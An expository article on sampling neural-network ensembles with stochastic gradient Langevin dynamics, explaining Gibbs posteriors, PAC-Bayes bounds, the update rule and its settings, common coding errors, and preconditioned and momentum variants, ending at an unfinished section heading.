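# Sampling neural network ensembles with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and what generalization theory proves about the samples

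## Ensembles, posteriors and the generalization gap

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces many neural networks from one training procedure. It takes minibatch gradient steps and adds a calibrated amount of Gaussian noise to every weight at each step. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced it in 2011 as a tool for Bayesian statistics that needs little computation. At the right noise level, the weights keep moving after they reach a low-loss region, and the points they visit are approximate random draws from a known probability distribution over networks. Saving some of those points gives an ensemble of networks whose predictions can be averaged. Markov chain theory is used to measure how close the draws come to the intended distribution, and statistical learning theory is used to bound the networks' error on data they were not trained on.

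### Training error, test error and the gap

The classifier is a neural network that maps an input x, such as an image, to a probability for each possible label y. The vector θ holds all its weights, often millions of them. The training set D holds n examples, which the theory assumes are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A loss function ℓ scores a prediction against the true label. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is an error rate. The log loss is −ln p(y | x, θ), where p(y | x, θ) is the probability the network assigns to the true label. The log loss is smooth, so gradient descent can use it, but it is also unbounded, which causes problems later.

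The training error is the average loss on the training set,

$$r(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

and the test error R(θ) is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The generalization gap is R(θ) − r(θ). (Terms vary. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, calls R itself the generalization error.) Anyone can compute r. Nobody can compute R exactly, because nobody knows the distribution, so the choice is between estimating it on held-out examples and proving a bound on it.

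If we choose the network before seeing the data and the loss lies between 0 and C, Hoeffding's inequality gives R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + C√(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 50,000 examples, an error rate as the loss and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is about half a percentage point. This argument doesn't apply to a trained network, because its weights depend on the examples that define r. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) stress in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* that large networks reach very small training errors even on data with random labels. In a two-class problem with random labels, every network has a true error rate of one half, so a network with a training error near zero may be excellent or useless.

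### Why several networks can beat one

How much an ensemble helps depends on how its members' mistakes overlap. Suppose three networks each misclassify 10% of inputs, and a user takes their majority vote. If all three fail on the same inputs, the vote also fails on 10%. If no two fail together, the vote is always right. If their errors are independent, the vote fails on 2.8%. The vote can also be worse than its members. If each pair of networks fails together on a separate 5% of inputs, each network still fails on 10%, but the vote fails on 15%.

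If the networks' errors are independent, the benefit of voting grows quickly with the number of voters. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, show that if M independent voters in a two-class problem each err with probability at most p < 1/2, their majority vote errs with probability at most exp(−2((M+1)/2 − Mp)²/M). For 25 voters at p = 0.1, that is below 0.02%. They also call the independence assumption unrealistic, and it is, because networks trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same hard examples.

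The usual method in practice is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random initializations. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks it as the de facto gold standard for measuring a network's uncertainty, ahead of approximate Bayesian methods, though the lead narrows once the members are well calibrated. The gain depends heavily on the problem. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensembles assign roughly 20% more likelihood to the test labels than a single network does on classic image benchmarks, but less than 1% more for classification on graphs.

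There are several ways to combine predictions, and the theorems depend on which one a user picks. Suppose the true label is "cat", the only alternative is "dog", and three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40.

| Rule | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | "cat" gets 0.60 | right |
| Majority vote | two networks out of three prefer "dog" | wrong |
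| Gibbs predictor | one network, drawn at random, decides | wrong two times in three |

The Gibbs predictor draws a new network for each input. Few people deploy it, but most of the theory is about it because its expected loss is the average of the members' losses, with no cancellation of errors between members.

The log loss of the ensemble's averaged probabilities never exceeds the Gibbs predictor's average log loss, because the logarithm is concave. Here the two losses are 0.51 and 0.59. For error rates, the vote's error is at most twice the Gibbs error. As *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) explains, this holds because at least half of the voting weight is wrong whenever the weighted vote is wrong. The vote's error can also be far below the Gibbs error. In the extreme case described in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), exactly 51 of 100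 voters are right on each input, so the vote is perfect while the Gibbs predictor errs 49% of the time.

### Prior, posterior and temperature

A deep ensemble gets its members by repeating the training run. The Bayesian approach starts instead from a probability distribution over networks. The prior π(θ) is a distribution over the weights that the user fixes before seeing the data, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the product of the probabilities that the network assigns to the n training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, and averaging predictions over the posterior gives the posterior predictive:

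$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

The second formula is an ensemble with infinitely many members, one for each setting of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability.

Learning theory uses a more general object, the Gibbs posterior, which reweights the prior by the training error:

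$$G_\beta(\theta) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\, e^{-\beta r(\theta)}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \int \pi(\theta)\, e^{-\beta r(\theta)}\, d\theta.$$

The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the data have no effect and the Gibbs posterior is the prior. As β grows, the posterior concentrates on the networks with the lowest training error. At a realistic value of β = 50,000, if two networks have equal prior density and their training errors differ by 0.001, the one with the lower error has e⁵⁰ times the posterior density of the other.

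Any loss can go into this formula. With log loss, n·r(θ) is the sum of −ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) over the training set, so e^(−n·r(θ)) is the likelihood. At β = n the Gibbs posterior is then prior times likelihood, divided by a constant, which is Bayes' rule. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain et al., 2016) uses this identity to connect the two fields. For any other β, the likelihood is raised to the power β/n. Bayesian papers usually write this exponent as 1/T, where T = n/β is the posterior temperature. T = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and T below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated than the Bayes posterior, as if each training example had appeared 1/T times. On a training set of 50,000, T = 0.1 means β = 500,000.

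Two papers that report the same temperature T may have sampled from different distributions. The Gibbs posterior applies the exponent 1/T to the likelihood alone. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020), whose experiments made cold posteriors a research topic, applies it to the prior as well, and so does *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026). *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) shows how to convert between the two for Gaussian priors. Raising a Gaussian of variance σ² to the power 1/T gives, after normalization, a Gaussian of variance Tσ². Applying the exponent to both likelihood and prior at T = 0.01, with a prior standard deviation of 1, therefore gives the same distribution as applying it to the likelihood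 alone at T = 0.01, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1.

Hauptvogel and Igel argue that posterior draws do not make good ensemble members. The posterior describes uncertainty about which single network is best, and under classical conditions it shrinks to a point as n grows, which leaves no diversity and no errors to cancel. Neural networks violate one of those conditions, that different weights always give different functions. There is also evidence that posterior draws can work well. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled the posteriors of moderately sized networks about as accurately as anyone had managed. Their Bayesian averages beat deep ensembles on data like the training data, but did surprisingly poorly when the test inputs came from a shifted distribution.

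### Why the posterior needs sampling

The denominator of the posterior is an integral over every possible setting of millions of weights, and it has no closed form. A grid with ten values per weight would need 10 to the power of a million points for a network of a million weights. The posterior also has many equivalent peaks, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. With the usual Gaussian prior, a layer of 100 hidden units alone gives 100! of them, more than 10¹⁵⁷. *BALI* (2024) cites this symmetry as a reason why exact computation is hopeless. The networks at these peaks all compute the same function, so a sampler can visit just one peak without affecting its predictions. The main difficulty comes from separate regions that hold different functions.

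Sampling avoids computing the integral. Z does not depend on θ, so the gradient of the log density is ∇ln π(θ) − β∇r(θ), and both terms are computable. A Markov chain Monte Carlo method uses such quantities to build a random walk that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its probability. The average (1/S) Σ p(y | x, θₛ) over S networks saved from the walk then approximates the posterior predictive.

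Accurate sampling takes a lot of computation. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which processes the full training set at every step. A single draw can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, and they ran the sampler on 512 of Google's AI chips. SGLD replaces the full gradient with a minibatch gradient and omits the correction step that would make the draws exact, so a step takes no more computation than in ordinary training. Sampling in general now takes much less computation than it did then. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who argue for wider use of such methods in *Position*, report that once a chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the optimization that found that point. In one comparison they include, which used an image network with 11.2 million weights, the sampled ensemble reached 91% accuracy and a deep ensemble reached 90%.

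### A first bound on the test error

Bounds for distributions over networks need a measure of how far training has moved the distribution away from the prior. The standard one is the KL divergence, or relative entropy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[\ln \frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") limits the average test error of networks drawn from ρ in terms of their average training error and this divergence. Here is one, essentially due to Olivier Catoni, in the form that Alquier proves. For a loss between 0 and C, any λ > 0 fixed in advance, and a prior π that does not depend on the data, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every distribution ρ satisfies

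$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[R(\theta)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[r(\theta)] + \frac{\lambda C^2}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

A random draw from ρ does about as well on new data as on the training data if ρ is not too far from the prior relative to the number of examples.

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the expected value of e^(λ(R−r)) for one fixed network. The same bound holds after averaging over the prior, provided the prior was chosen without the data. An identity of Donsker and Varadhan then replaces the prior with any other distribution ρ and adds a KL(ρ‖π) term. Markov's inequality turns the bound on the expected value into a bound that holds with high probability. The result holds for all ρ simultaneously, including the ρ that training produces.

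At the best λ, the last two terms add up to C√((KL + ln(1/δ))/2n). With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 2,000, the bound on the error-rate gap is about 14 percentage points. If the network has a million weights and ρ only narrows each weight's standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's, the KL divergence is about 1.8 per weight, or 1.8 million in total. The bound on the gap then exceeds 4, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Alquier reports that Dziugaite and Roy in 2017 obtained bounds of 0.16 to 0.22 on the MNIST digits for networks whose real error was about 0.03, and that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later obtained a bound of 0.0279 where the test error was 0.02. Both groups, however, trained their distributions to make the bound small, which SGLD does not do.

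The ρ that minimizes the right-hand side is the Gibbs posterior G_β with β = λ. The second term then becomes βC²/8n. At β = n it is C²/8, or 0.125 for an error rate, and more data does not reduce it. Germain and colleagues note the same defect in a similar bound and repair it by taking λ = √n. The matching Gibbs posterior then has T = √n, about 224 for 50,000 examples, which is hundreds of times higher than the temperatures below 1 that gave Wenzel and colleagues their best predictions.

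This bound has two more limitations for SGLD ensembles. It requires a bounded loss, so it applies to the error rate of networks sampled with log loss but not directly to the log loss. It also concerns the Gibbs predictor rather than the ensemble's vote. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) observes that most analyses of this type do not directly control the vote's generalization gap; sharper ones use the tandem loss, the probability that two members are wrong on the same example.

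Nobody can write down the density of the weights after thousands of noisy SGLD steps, and without it the KL divergence in the bound can't be computed. The formula for the Gibbs posterior doesn't solve this, because the samples follow that posterior only approximately. Anyone who trains an ensemble this way therefore has to ask whether the samples represent the posterior and what can be proved about their test error.

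## The update rule and how to set it

SGLD samples from the posterior only if the noise in each step has the right size relative to the gradient. That size comes from the Langevin diffusion, a continuous-time random process that SGLD approximates in small steps.

### From the diffusion to the algorithm

It helps to fold the prior into the loss. Let f(θ) = r(θ) − (1/β) ln π(θ), so that the Gibbs posterior is e^(−βf(θ)) divided by a constant. The Langevin diffusion for this target is

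$$d\theta_t = -\nabla f(\theta_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2/\beta}\;dB_t,$$

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a time h is Gaussian with variance h in each coordinate. The gradient term moves the weights downhill on f. The noise term moves them at random, and a larger β makes it weaker.

To see where this process ends up, picture a huge number of copies of the network, each moving independently by this rule. Let p(θ, t) be the density of copies at the point θ at time t. It obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

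$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\left(p\,\nabla f + \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla p\right).$$

The bracket is the net flow of copies with its sign reversed. The gradient carries copies downhill, which gives p∇f, and the noise spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones, which gives (1/β)∇p. If p is proportional to e^(−βf), then ∇p = −βp∇f, and the bracket becomes p∇f − p∇f = 0. The two flows cancel at every point, so the density stops changing. *Laplacian Smoothing Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2019) gives this argument in a few lines for a slightly more general process. *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (Ma, Chen and Fox, 2015) shows that the stationary distribution is unique when the noise acts in every direction, as it does here. The argument also holds when the posterior has several peaks, but it doesn't determine how long the copies take to settle.

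A program has to move in finite steps. Over a short time η the gradient changes little, so the program holds it fixed, and the Brownian motion contributes a Gaussian of variance η per coordinate:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla f(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim N(0, I).$$

This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Nemeth and Fearnhead, 2019) traces to papers from 1975 and 1981. Each update uses a fixed gradient, but the gradient changes during the step, so the chain's long-run distribution differs slightly from the posterior. The Metropolis-adjusted version removes this error by treating each step as a proposal, which it accepts or rejects at random with a probability that depends on the posterior density at the old and new points. The unadjusted algorithm omits this test. Both the test and the gradient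 require a pass over all n examples.

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced the full gradient with a minibatch gradient and dropped the test. (*Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2017) credits an earlier form of the method to Lamberton and Pagès in 2002.) The average gradient over b randomly chosen examples has the full gradient ∇r as its expected value, so the replacement adds noise but no systematic error to the gradient. The SGLD update is

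$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left[\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla\ell(\theta_t; x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla\ln\pi(\theta_t)\right] + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\xi_t,$$

where S_t is the minibatch at step t. Welling and Teh write it in terms of the log posterior, with a step size ε:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left[\nabla\ln\pi(\theta_t) + \frac{n}{b}\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_t)\right] + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\xi_t.$$

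With log loss and β = n, the two formulas give the same update when η = εn/2. For 50,000 examples, ε = 4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to η = 0.01. An advantage of the mean-loss form is that η is directly comparable to the learning rate of ordinary training, as Marceau-Caron and Ollivier (2017) point out in *Natural Langevin Dynamics for Neural Networks*. Other papers use different conventions, so a reader copying a step size should check the noise term first. Ma and colleagues write the noise variance as 2ε, so their ε is half of Welling and Teh's.

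### Why the accept–reject test can go

Each update contains injected noise with variance ε and minibatch noise with variance (ε/2)²V, where V is the variance of the minibatch estimate of the log-posterior gradient. Halving ε halves the variance of the injected noise but cuts that of the minibatch noise to a quarter, so for small enough steps the injected noise dominates and the update is close to a Langevin step with the full gradient. The error from finite steps also shrinks with ε, and the probability that a Metropolis test would reject an update approaches zero, so Welling and Teh omit the test.

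To argue that a chain whose step sizes shrink towards zero reaches the posterior, Welling and Teh group the steps into blocks. The step sizes in each block add up to a small number ε₀, so later blocks contain more steps. The injected noise in a block has total variance ε₀, while the variance of the accumulated minibatch noise is of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes, which goes to zero in later blocks. A late block therefore acts like one full-gradient Langevin step of size ε₀. They call this argument intuitive and leave a solid proof of convergence to future work. According to *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015), Teh and co-authors later proved convergence for decreasing steps.

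The 2011 experiments are small, but they compare SGLD with a sampler that keeps the accept-reject test. On ten channels of brain recordings with 17,730 time points, SGLD drew 500,000 samples in 800 seconds and the corrected sampler drew 100,000 in 9,000 seconds, so SGLD was about 56 times faster per sample. Two-dimensional slices of the two posteriors looked very similar by eye. Both chains started from the same good solution, so the comparison shows agreement within one region and doesn't test whether either chain would find others.

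### The algorithm and one update in numbers

In the mean-loss convention, with a Gaussian prior of variance σ² on every weight, the procedure is:

```
inputs: n training examples, batch size b, step sizes η_1, η_2, ...,
        inverse temperature β (β = n for Bayes' rule),
        prior variance σ², burn-in B, thinning interval K, steps T

θ ← weights of a trained network, or a random initialization
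samples ← empty list
for t = 1 to T:
    draw b training examples at random
    g ← average gradient of the log loss over the b examples
    g ← g + θ / (β σ²)                      (Gaussian prior)
    ξ ← one standard normal number per weight
    θ ← θ − η_t g + sqrt(2 η_t / β) ξ
    if t > B and t − B is a multiple of K:
        add a copy of θ to samples

to predict: average p(y | x, θ) over samples
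```

Suppose n = β = 50,000, b = 100, η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, and a single weight has a current value of 0.30 and an average minibatch gradient of 0.02. The prior adds 0.30/50,000 = 0.000006 to the gradient, so g = 0.020006 and the gradient part of the step is −0.00020. The noise has standard deviation √(0.02/50,000) = 0.00063. If the random draw is ξ = 1.2, the noise part is +0.00076, and the new weight is 0.30056.

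Welling and Teh's form gives the same number. The summed log-likelihood gradient over the minibatch is −2. Multiplying it by n/b = 500 gives −1,000, and adding the prior's −0.3 gives −1,000.3. Multiplying that by ε/2 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ gives −0.00020, and the noise standard deviation √ε is 0.00063.

In this step the noise is more than three times as large as the gradient part, and the weight moves uphill. Over many steps, the gradient has the larger effect if its direction persists, because the noise partly cancels itself. Over 10,000 steps, a constant gradient of this size would move the weight by 2, while the noise would move it by about 0.06.

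### Coding errors

SGLD differs from ordinary training by one line of code. If a constant in that line is wrong, the program still runs without an error message but samples from a different distribution. The table uses the settings of the worked example.

| Mistake | What the chain does instead | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Summing minibatch gradients in the ε form without the factor n/b | Counts 100 examples instead of 50,000 | Starting from a trained network, the training loss climbs towards that of an untrained one |
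| Writing the noise as √(2η), without β | Adds noise of 0.14 per step instead of 0.00063 | The loss jumps to chance level or overflows within a few steps |
| Passing the variance 2η/β to a function that expects a standard deviation | Adds noise of 0.0000004 per step | The run looks like ordinary training, and the saved networks hardly differ |
| Adding θ/σ² instead of θ/(βσ²) to the mean-loss gradient | Uses a prior of standard deviation 0.0045 instead of 1 | Weights shrink towards zero and the network underfits |

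Errors that make the noise too small are the hardest to notice, because the results often look good. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier found that the published code of a well-known SGLD variant produced noise of variance 2η/n² instead of the correct 2η/n. In the worked example, that error would cut the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 224 and sample at a posterior temperature of 1/50,000. With the correct noise, they could not reproduce the variant's good published results. In their own tests on the MNIST digits, with a network of two 400-unit layers, a correct SGLD ensemble reached 98.10% accuracy, against 98.24% for plain gradient descent and 98.61% for dropout, which switches off random units during training.

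A short run on a problem with a known answer catches every error in the table. Bayesian linear regression with Gaussian noise works well because its posterior is Gaussian, with known formulas for the mean and covariance.

### Choosing the settings

**Prior variance.** In the mean-loss form, a Gaussian prior is the same as ordinary weight decay with coefficient 1/(βσ²), or 0.00002 in the worked example. *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses σ² = 1 by default. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept 0.1 because it did best on validation data. They also tried putting a prior on the variance itself, which came close to the best fixed value without any search.

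The shape of the prior can matter more than the choice of sampler. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran SGLD on MNIST using a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, about 2.4 million weights in total. Accuracy was 95.2% with a Gaussian prior and 98.0% with a horseshoe prior, which pulls most weights close to zero and lets a few grow large. The network has far more weights than there are images, so the data barely constrain many of the weights, and the prior determines how widely the samples of those weights spread.

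In regression, the squared error is a log loss only for a specified noise variance. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier warn that setting this variance to 1 by default usually describes the errors badly and gives a poor posterior.

**Batch size and step size.** A user has to choose these together, because both determine the minibatch noise. Welling and Teh give a condition under which the injected noise dominates in every direction. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. In the worst direction, the ratio of minibatch noise variance to injected noise variance is

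$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon\, n^2 \lambda}{4b} = \frac{\eta\, n \lambda}{2b},$$

and it should be far below 1. In the worked example α = 2.5λ. If λ is 1, the minibatch noise is 2.5 times the injected noise, and the chain is still closer to an optimizer than to a sampler. Getting down to α = 0.1, the threshold Welling and Teh used in one experiment, takes a step size of 0.0004 or a batch of 2,500.

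At a fixed α, a batch ten times larger allows a step ten times longer, so the amount of data processed per unit of diffusion time stays the same. Welling and Teh estimate that at the threshold the chain needs on the order of n/b steps, or one pass through the data, to cross the posterior. Nagapetyan, Duncan and colleagues (2017) similarly conclude in *The True Cost of SGLD* that once the step is small enough to control the bias, reaching a given accuracy takes about the same amount of computation for every batch size.

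The control-variate method avoids this problem with a better gradient estimate. It computes the full gradient once at a reference point θ̂, usually the end of an optimization run, and then uses minibatches only to estimate how the gradient at θ differs from the one at θ̂. Nemeth and Fearnhead show that when the posterior is concentrated around θ̂, the variance of the log-posterior gradient estimate falls from order n²/b to order n/b. Far from θ̂, the variance can be larger than with the simple estimator. The analysis also assumes strong convexity, which neural networks don't have, and a chain that moves to a different region would need a new reference point.

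**Schedule.** Welling and Teh require step sizes that satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\varepsilon_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\varepsilon_t^2 < \infty.$$

If the step sizes had a finite sum, the chain could run out of diffusion time before it reached the posterior. Requiring their squares to have a finite sum makes the accumulated minibatch noise die out. The usual schedule, ε_t = a(c + t)^(−γ) with 0.5 < γ ≤ 1, meets both conditions. In a two-parameter demonstration, Welling and Teh let the step fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 over a million updates with γ = 0.55, which gives a ≈ 0.2 and c ≈ 231. The condition on squares is sufficient but not necessary. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier cite a result that the best long-run decay rate is t^(−1/3), for which the squares have an infinite sum.

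Published experiments often ignore these conditions. Li and colleagues assume both in their convergence theorem, but then halve the step after every fixed number of epochs (passes through the data). Those steps form a geometric series, so their sum is finite and the theorem doesn't cover the schedule they ran. Many users keep the step constant, which leaves a permanent bias but lets the chain keep moving. Welling and Teh suggested doing this once the rejection rate is negligible. Zhang and Ou (2018), in *Learning Sparse Structured Ensembles with SG-MCMC and Network Pruning*, tried both kinds of schedule and got better ensembles from constant steps, though they report numbers only for constant steps. They measured prediction quality, which is weak evidence about which schedule represents the posterior better. Steps can also rise and fall in cycles to help the chain reach several regions.

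The curvature of the loss limits how large the step size η can be. If f is quadratic with curvature k along some direction, each update multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηk before adding noise, and the chain diverges when η exceeds 2/k. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. With two layers, the gradient grows like the cube of the distance, so any fixed step overshoots when the weights are far enough away. This violates the assumptions behind most convergence theorems for SGLD, although a chain that starts near a minimum may never get that far.

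Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how sensitive samplers are to step size. They started chains at minima of linear networks for which theory gives the exact local learning coefficient, a number that measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold drops. A sampler that explores the neighbourhood correctly should recover this number. On networks of about 10 million weights, SGLD was right on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs at those step sizes diverged. On a small language model, SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but wrong estimates without warning. A stable loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the step is right, and it is safer to rerun the chain with a smaller step and see whether the estimate changes.

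The early part of a run, called burn-in, reflects the starting point, so users discard it. Welling and Teh start collecting samples when α falls below their threshold, which took about 10,000 iterations in one experiment. Rajpal and colleagues discard the first 100 of 200 epochs. Starting from a trained network shortens burn-in.

Thinning means saving only every K-th network to reduce memory use and prediction time. Successive networks differ by one small step, so storing them all adds almost no information. Li and colleagues measure this with the autocorrelation time τ, the number of steps over which networks in the chain stay correlated. A run of T steps gives about as much information as T/(2τ) independent draws. If τ is 500, a run of 100,000 steps is equivalent to about 100 independent draws, and saving every 1,000th network keeps most of the information. Storing 1,000 samples of Rajpal's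 network would take nearly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Published runs often save one network every 100 steps. Zhang and Ou found that networks spread across the whole run made a better ensemble than the same number taken from its end.

### Preconditioning

The direction with the highest curvature limits the step size η, and the direction with the lowest curvature then determines how long the chain has to run. If the curvature is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, η must stay below 0.02, and at a step size near that limit the chain's position along the flatter direction takes about 5,000 updates to decorrelate. Preconditioning gives each direction its own step size by multiplying the gradient by a matrix G and the noise by G^(1/2).

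A fixed G doesn't change the target. It appears in front of both terms in the Fokker–Planck bracket, which still cancel, so the preconditioned chain is just SGLD in rescaled coordinates. Optimizers such as RMSprop, however, adjust the scaling continually, using a running average of recent squared gradients. Li and colleagues carried this over to SGLD under the name pSGLD:

$$V_t = aV_{t-1} + (1-a)\,\bar g_t^2, \qquad G_t = \frac{1}{\lambda + \sqrt{V_t}},$$

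where ḡ_t is the average minibatch gradient and all operations apply to each weight separately. Their defaults are a = 0.99 and λ = 10⁻⁵. A weight with small recent gradients gets a longer step and more noise.

Here G depends on θ, so the cancellation fails. In one dimension, the noise term in the Fokker–Planck equation becomes (1/β)(Gp)′ = (1/β)Gp′ + (1/β)G′p, and the gradient term cancels only the Gp′ part. To cancel the other part, the update needs an extra drift proportional to G′, or in many dimensions to the vector Γ with entries Γᵢ = Σⱼ ∂Gᵢⱼ/∂θⱼ. Ma and colleagues show how to build this drift into any sampler of this kind. For an RMSprop-style G, it involves second derivatives of the loss, which roughly doubles the time and memory of a step. Li and colleagues leave it out, arguing that V depends on the current weights only through a term scaled by 1 − a, so the omission adds an error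 of order (1 − a)²/a³, about 0.0001 at their default a.

Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2024), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, show what is wrong with that argument. When steps are small, the weights hardly move during the averaging window, so V is practically equal to the current squared gradient and G depends on the current weights in full. The true correction is then 1/(1 − a) times larger than the one Li and colleagues judged negligible. In one dimension, with full gradients and vanishing steps, a chain that leaves the correction out samples

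$$\frac{p(\theta\mid D)}{G(\theta)}$$

up to a constant. Keeping the correction at the size Li and colleagues calculate, which is too small by the factor 1 − a, barely helps. The density is then p(θ | D) G(θ)^(−a), with a close to 1. At a peak of the posterior the gradient is zero, G is enormous, and the sampled density almost vanishes. The intuition is that a chain taking longer steps in some region spends less time there. Rensmeyer and Niggemann confirmed this by running the published pSGLD code for ten million steps on a standard normal distribution. The histogram had a deep hole at zero, where the target is highest. Rescaling the correction by 1/(1 − a) repairs the method but brings back the expensive derivatives.

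This proves that pSGLD can be badly biased, but it is less certain how much the bias affects a real network. With minibatches, V also contains the variance of the gradient noise, which doesn't vanish at a minimum, so G should vary much less there than in the one-dimensional test. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers and found that the RMSprop version was the best at recovering local geometry in the larger networks. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD and failed quickly and visibly when the step was too large. However, it consistently overestimated the local learning coefficient at less degenerate minima of small networks, for reasons they couldn't explain. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier, using correct noise, saw no clear gain in prediction from the RMSprop scaling, with 98.17% on MNIST against 98.10% without it. A cautious user can get much of the benefit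 by estimating G during burn-in and then freezing it, which restores the exact cancellation.

### Adaptive step sizes

Rajpal and colleagues avoid the correction term in another way. Their method, SA-SGLD, from November 2025, uses one step size for all weights and changes it as the chain moves. A running average ζ of the squared gradient norm sets the step through

$$\eta_t = \psi(\zeta_t)\,\eta_0, \qquad \psi(\zeta) = m\,\frac{\zeta^{r} + M/m}{\zeta^{r} + 1},$$

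so the step lies between mη₀, where gradients are large, and Mη₀, where they are small. Their MNIST runs use m = 0.5, M = 2 and r = 0.25. The chain again spends too little time where its steps are long, but now the remedy is simple. Weighting each saved network by its step size restores the right proportions, and no second derivatives are needed. They prove that the weighted averages have a bias proportional to η₀, under assumptions that include smooth gradients and some bounds on the weights that they have not yet proved.

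SA-SGLD's accuracy gains over SGLD are modest so far. With the Gaussian prior, both reached 95.2%. With the horseshoe prior, which makes the posterior more sharply curved, SA-SGLD raised accuracy from 98.03% to 98.12% and lowered log loss from 0.086 to 0.080. Its clearer benefit is stability, since it still worked at an average step size of 0.5, around which plain SGLD diverged. However, the SA-SGLD paper's formula for predictions uses an equal-weight average, while its theorem covers only the weighted one. A single step size also can't help when some directions are much steeper than others, a problem that preconditioning addresses.

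### Momentum

Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which Chen, Fox and Guestrin introduced in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2014), gives every weight a velocity. The gradient and the noise change the velocity, and the velocity changes the weight, so the chain tends to keep its direction for several steps instead of taking a fresh random step each time. The update resembles gradient descent with momentum plus noise. Using minibatch gradients in the older Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method gives the wrong stationary distribution, because the minibatch noise keeps adding energy. SGHMC includes a friction term that removes energy at a matching rate, and the user must choose the friction as well as the step size. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests, momentum methods were the most accurate on networks of up to about 10,000 weights, and the RMSprop and Adam-style samplers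 overtook them on larger ones.

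## How far the samples lie from the posterior

An average over saved SGLD networks differs from the true posterior average for four reasons. The finite step size gives the chain a slightly wrong long-run distribution, and minibatch noise distorts it further. A chain that stops too early still reflects its starting point. Successive networks are correlated, so their average fluctuates more than an average over the same number of independent draws. A longer run reduces the errors from the starting point and from correlation, but at a fixed step size it does not reduce the errors from the step size and the minibatches, which together make up the chain's bias.

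### A Gaussian mean, solved exactly

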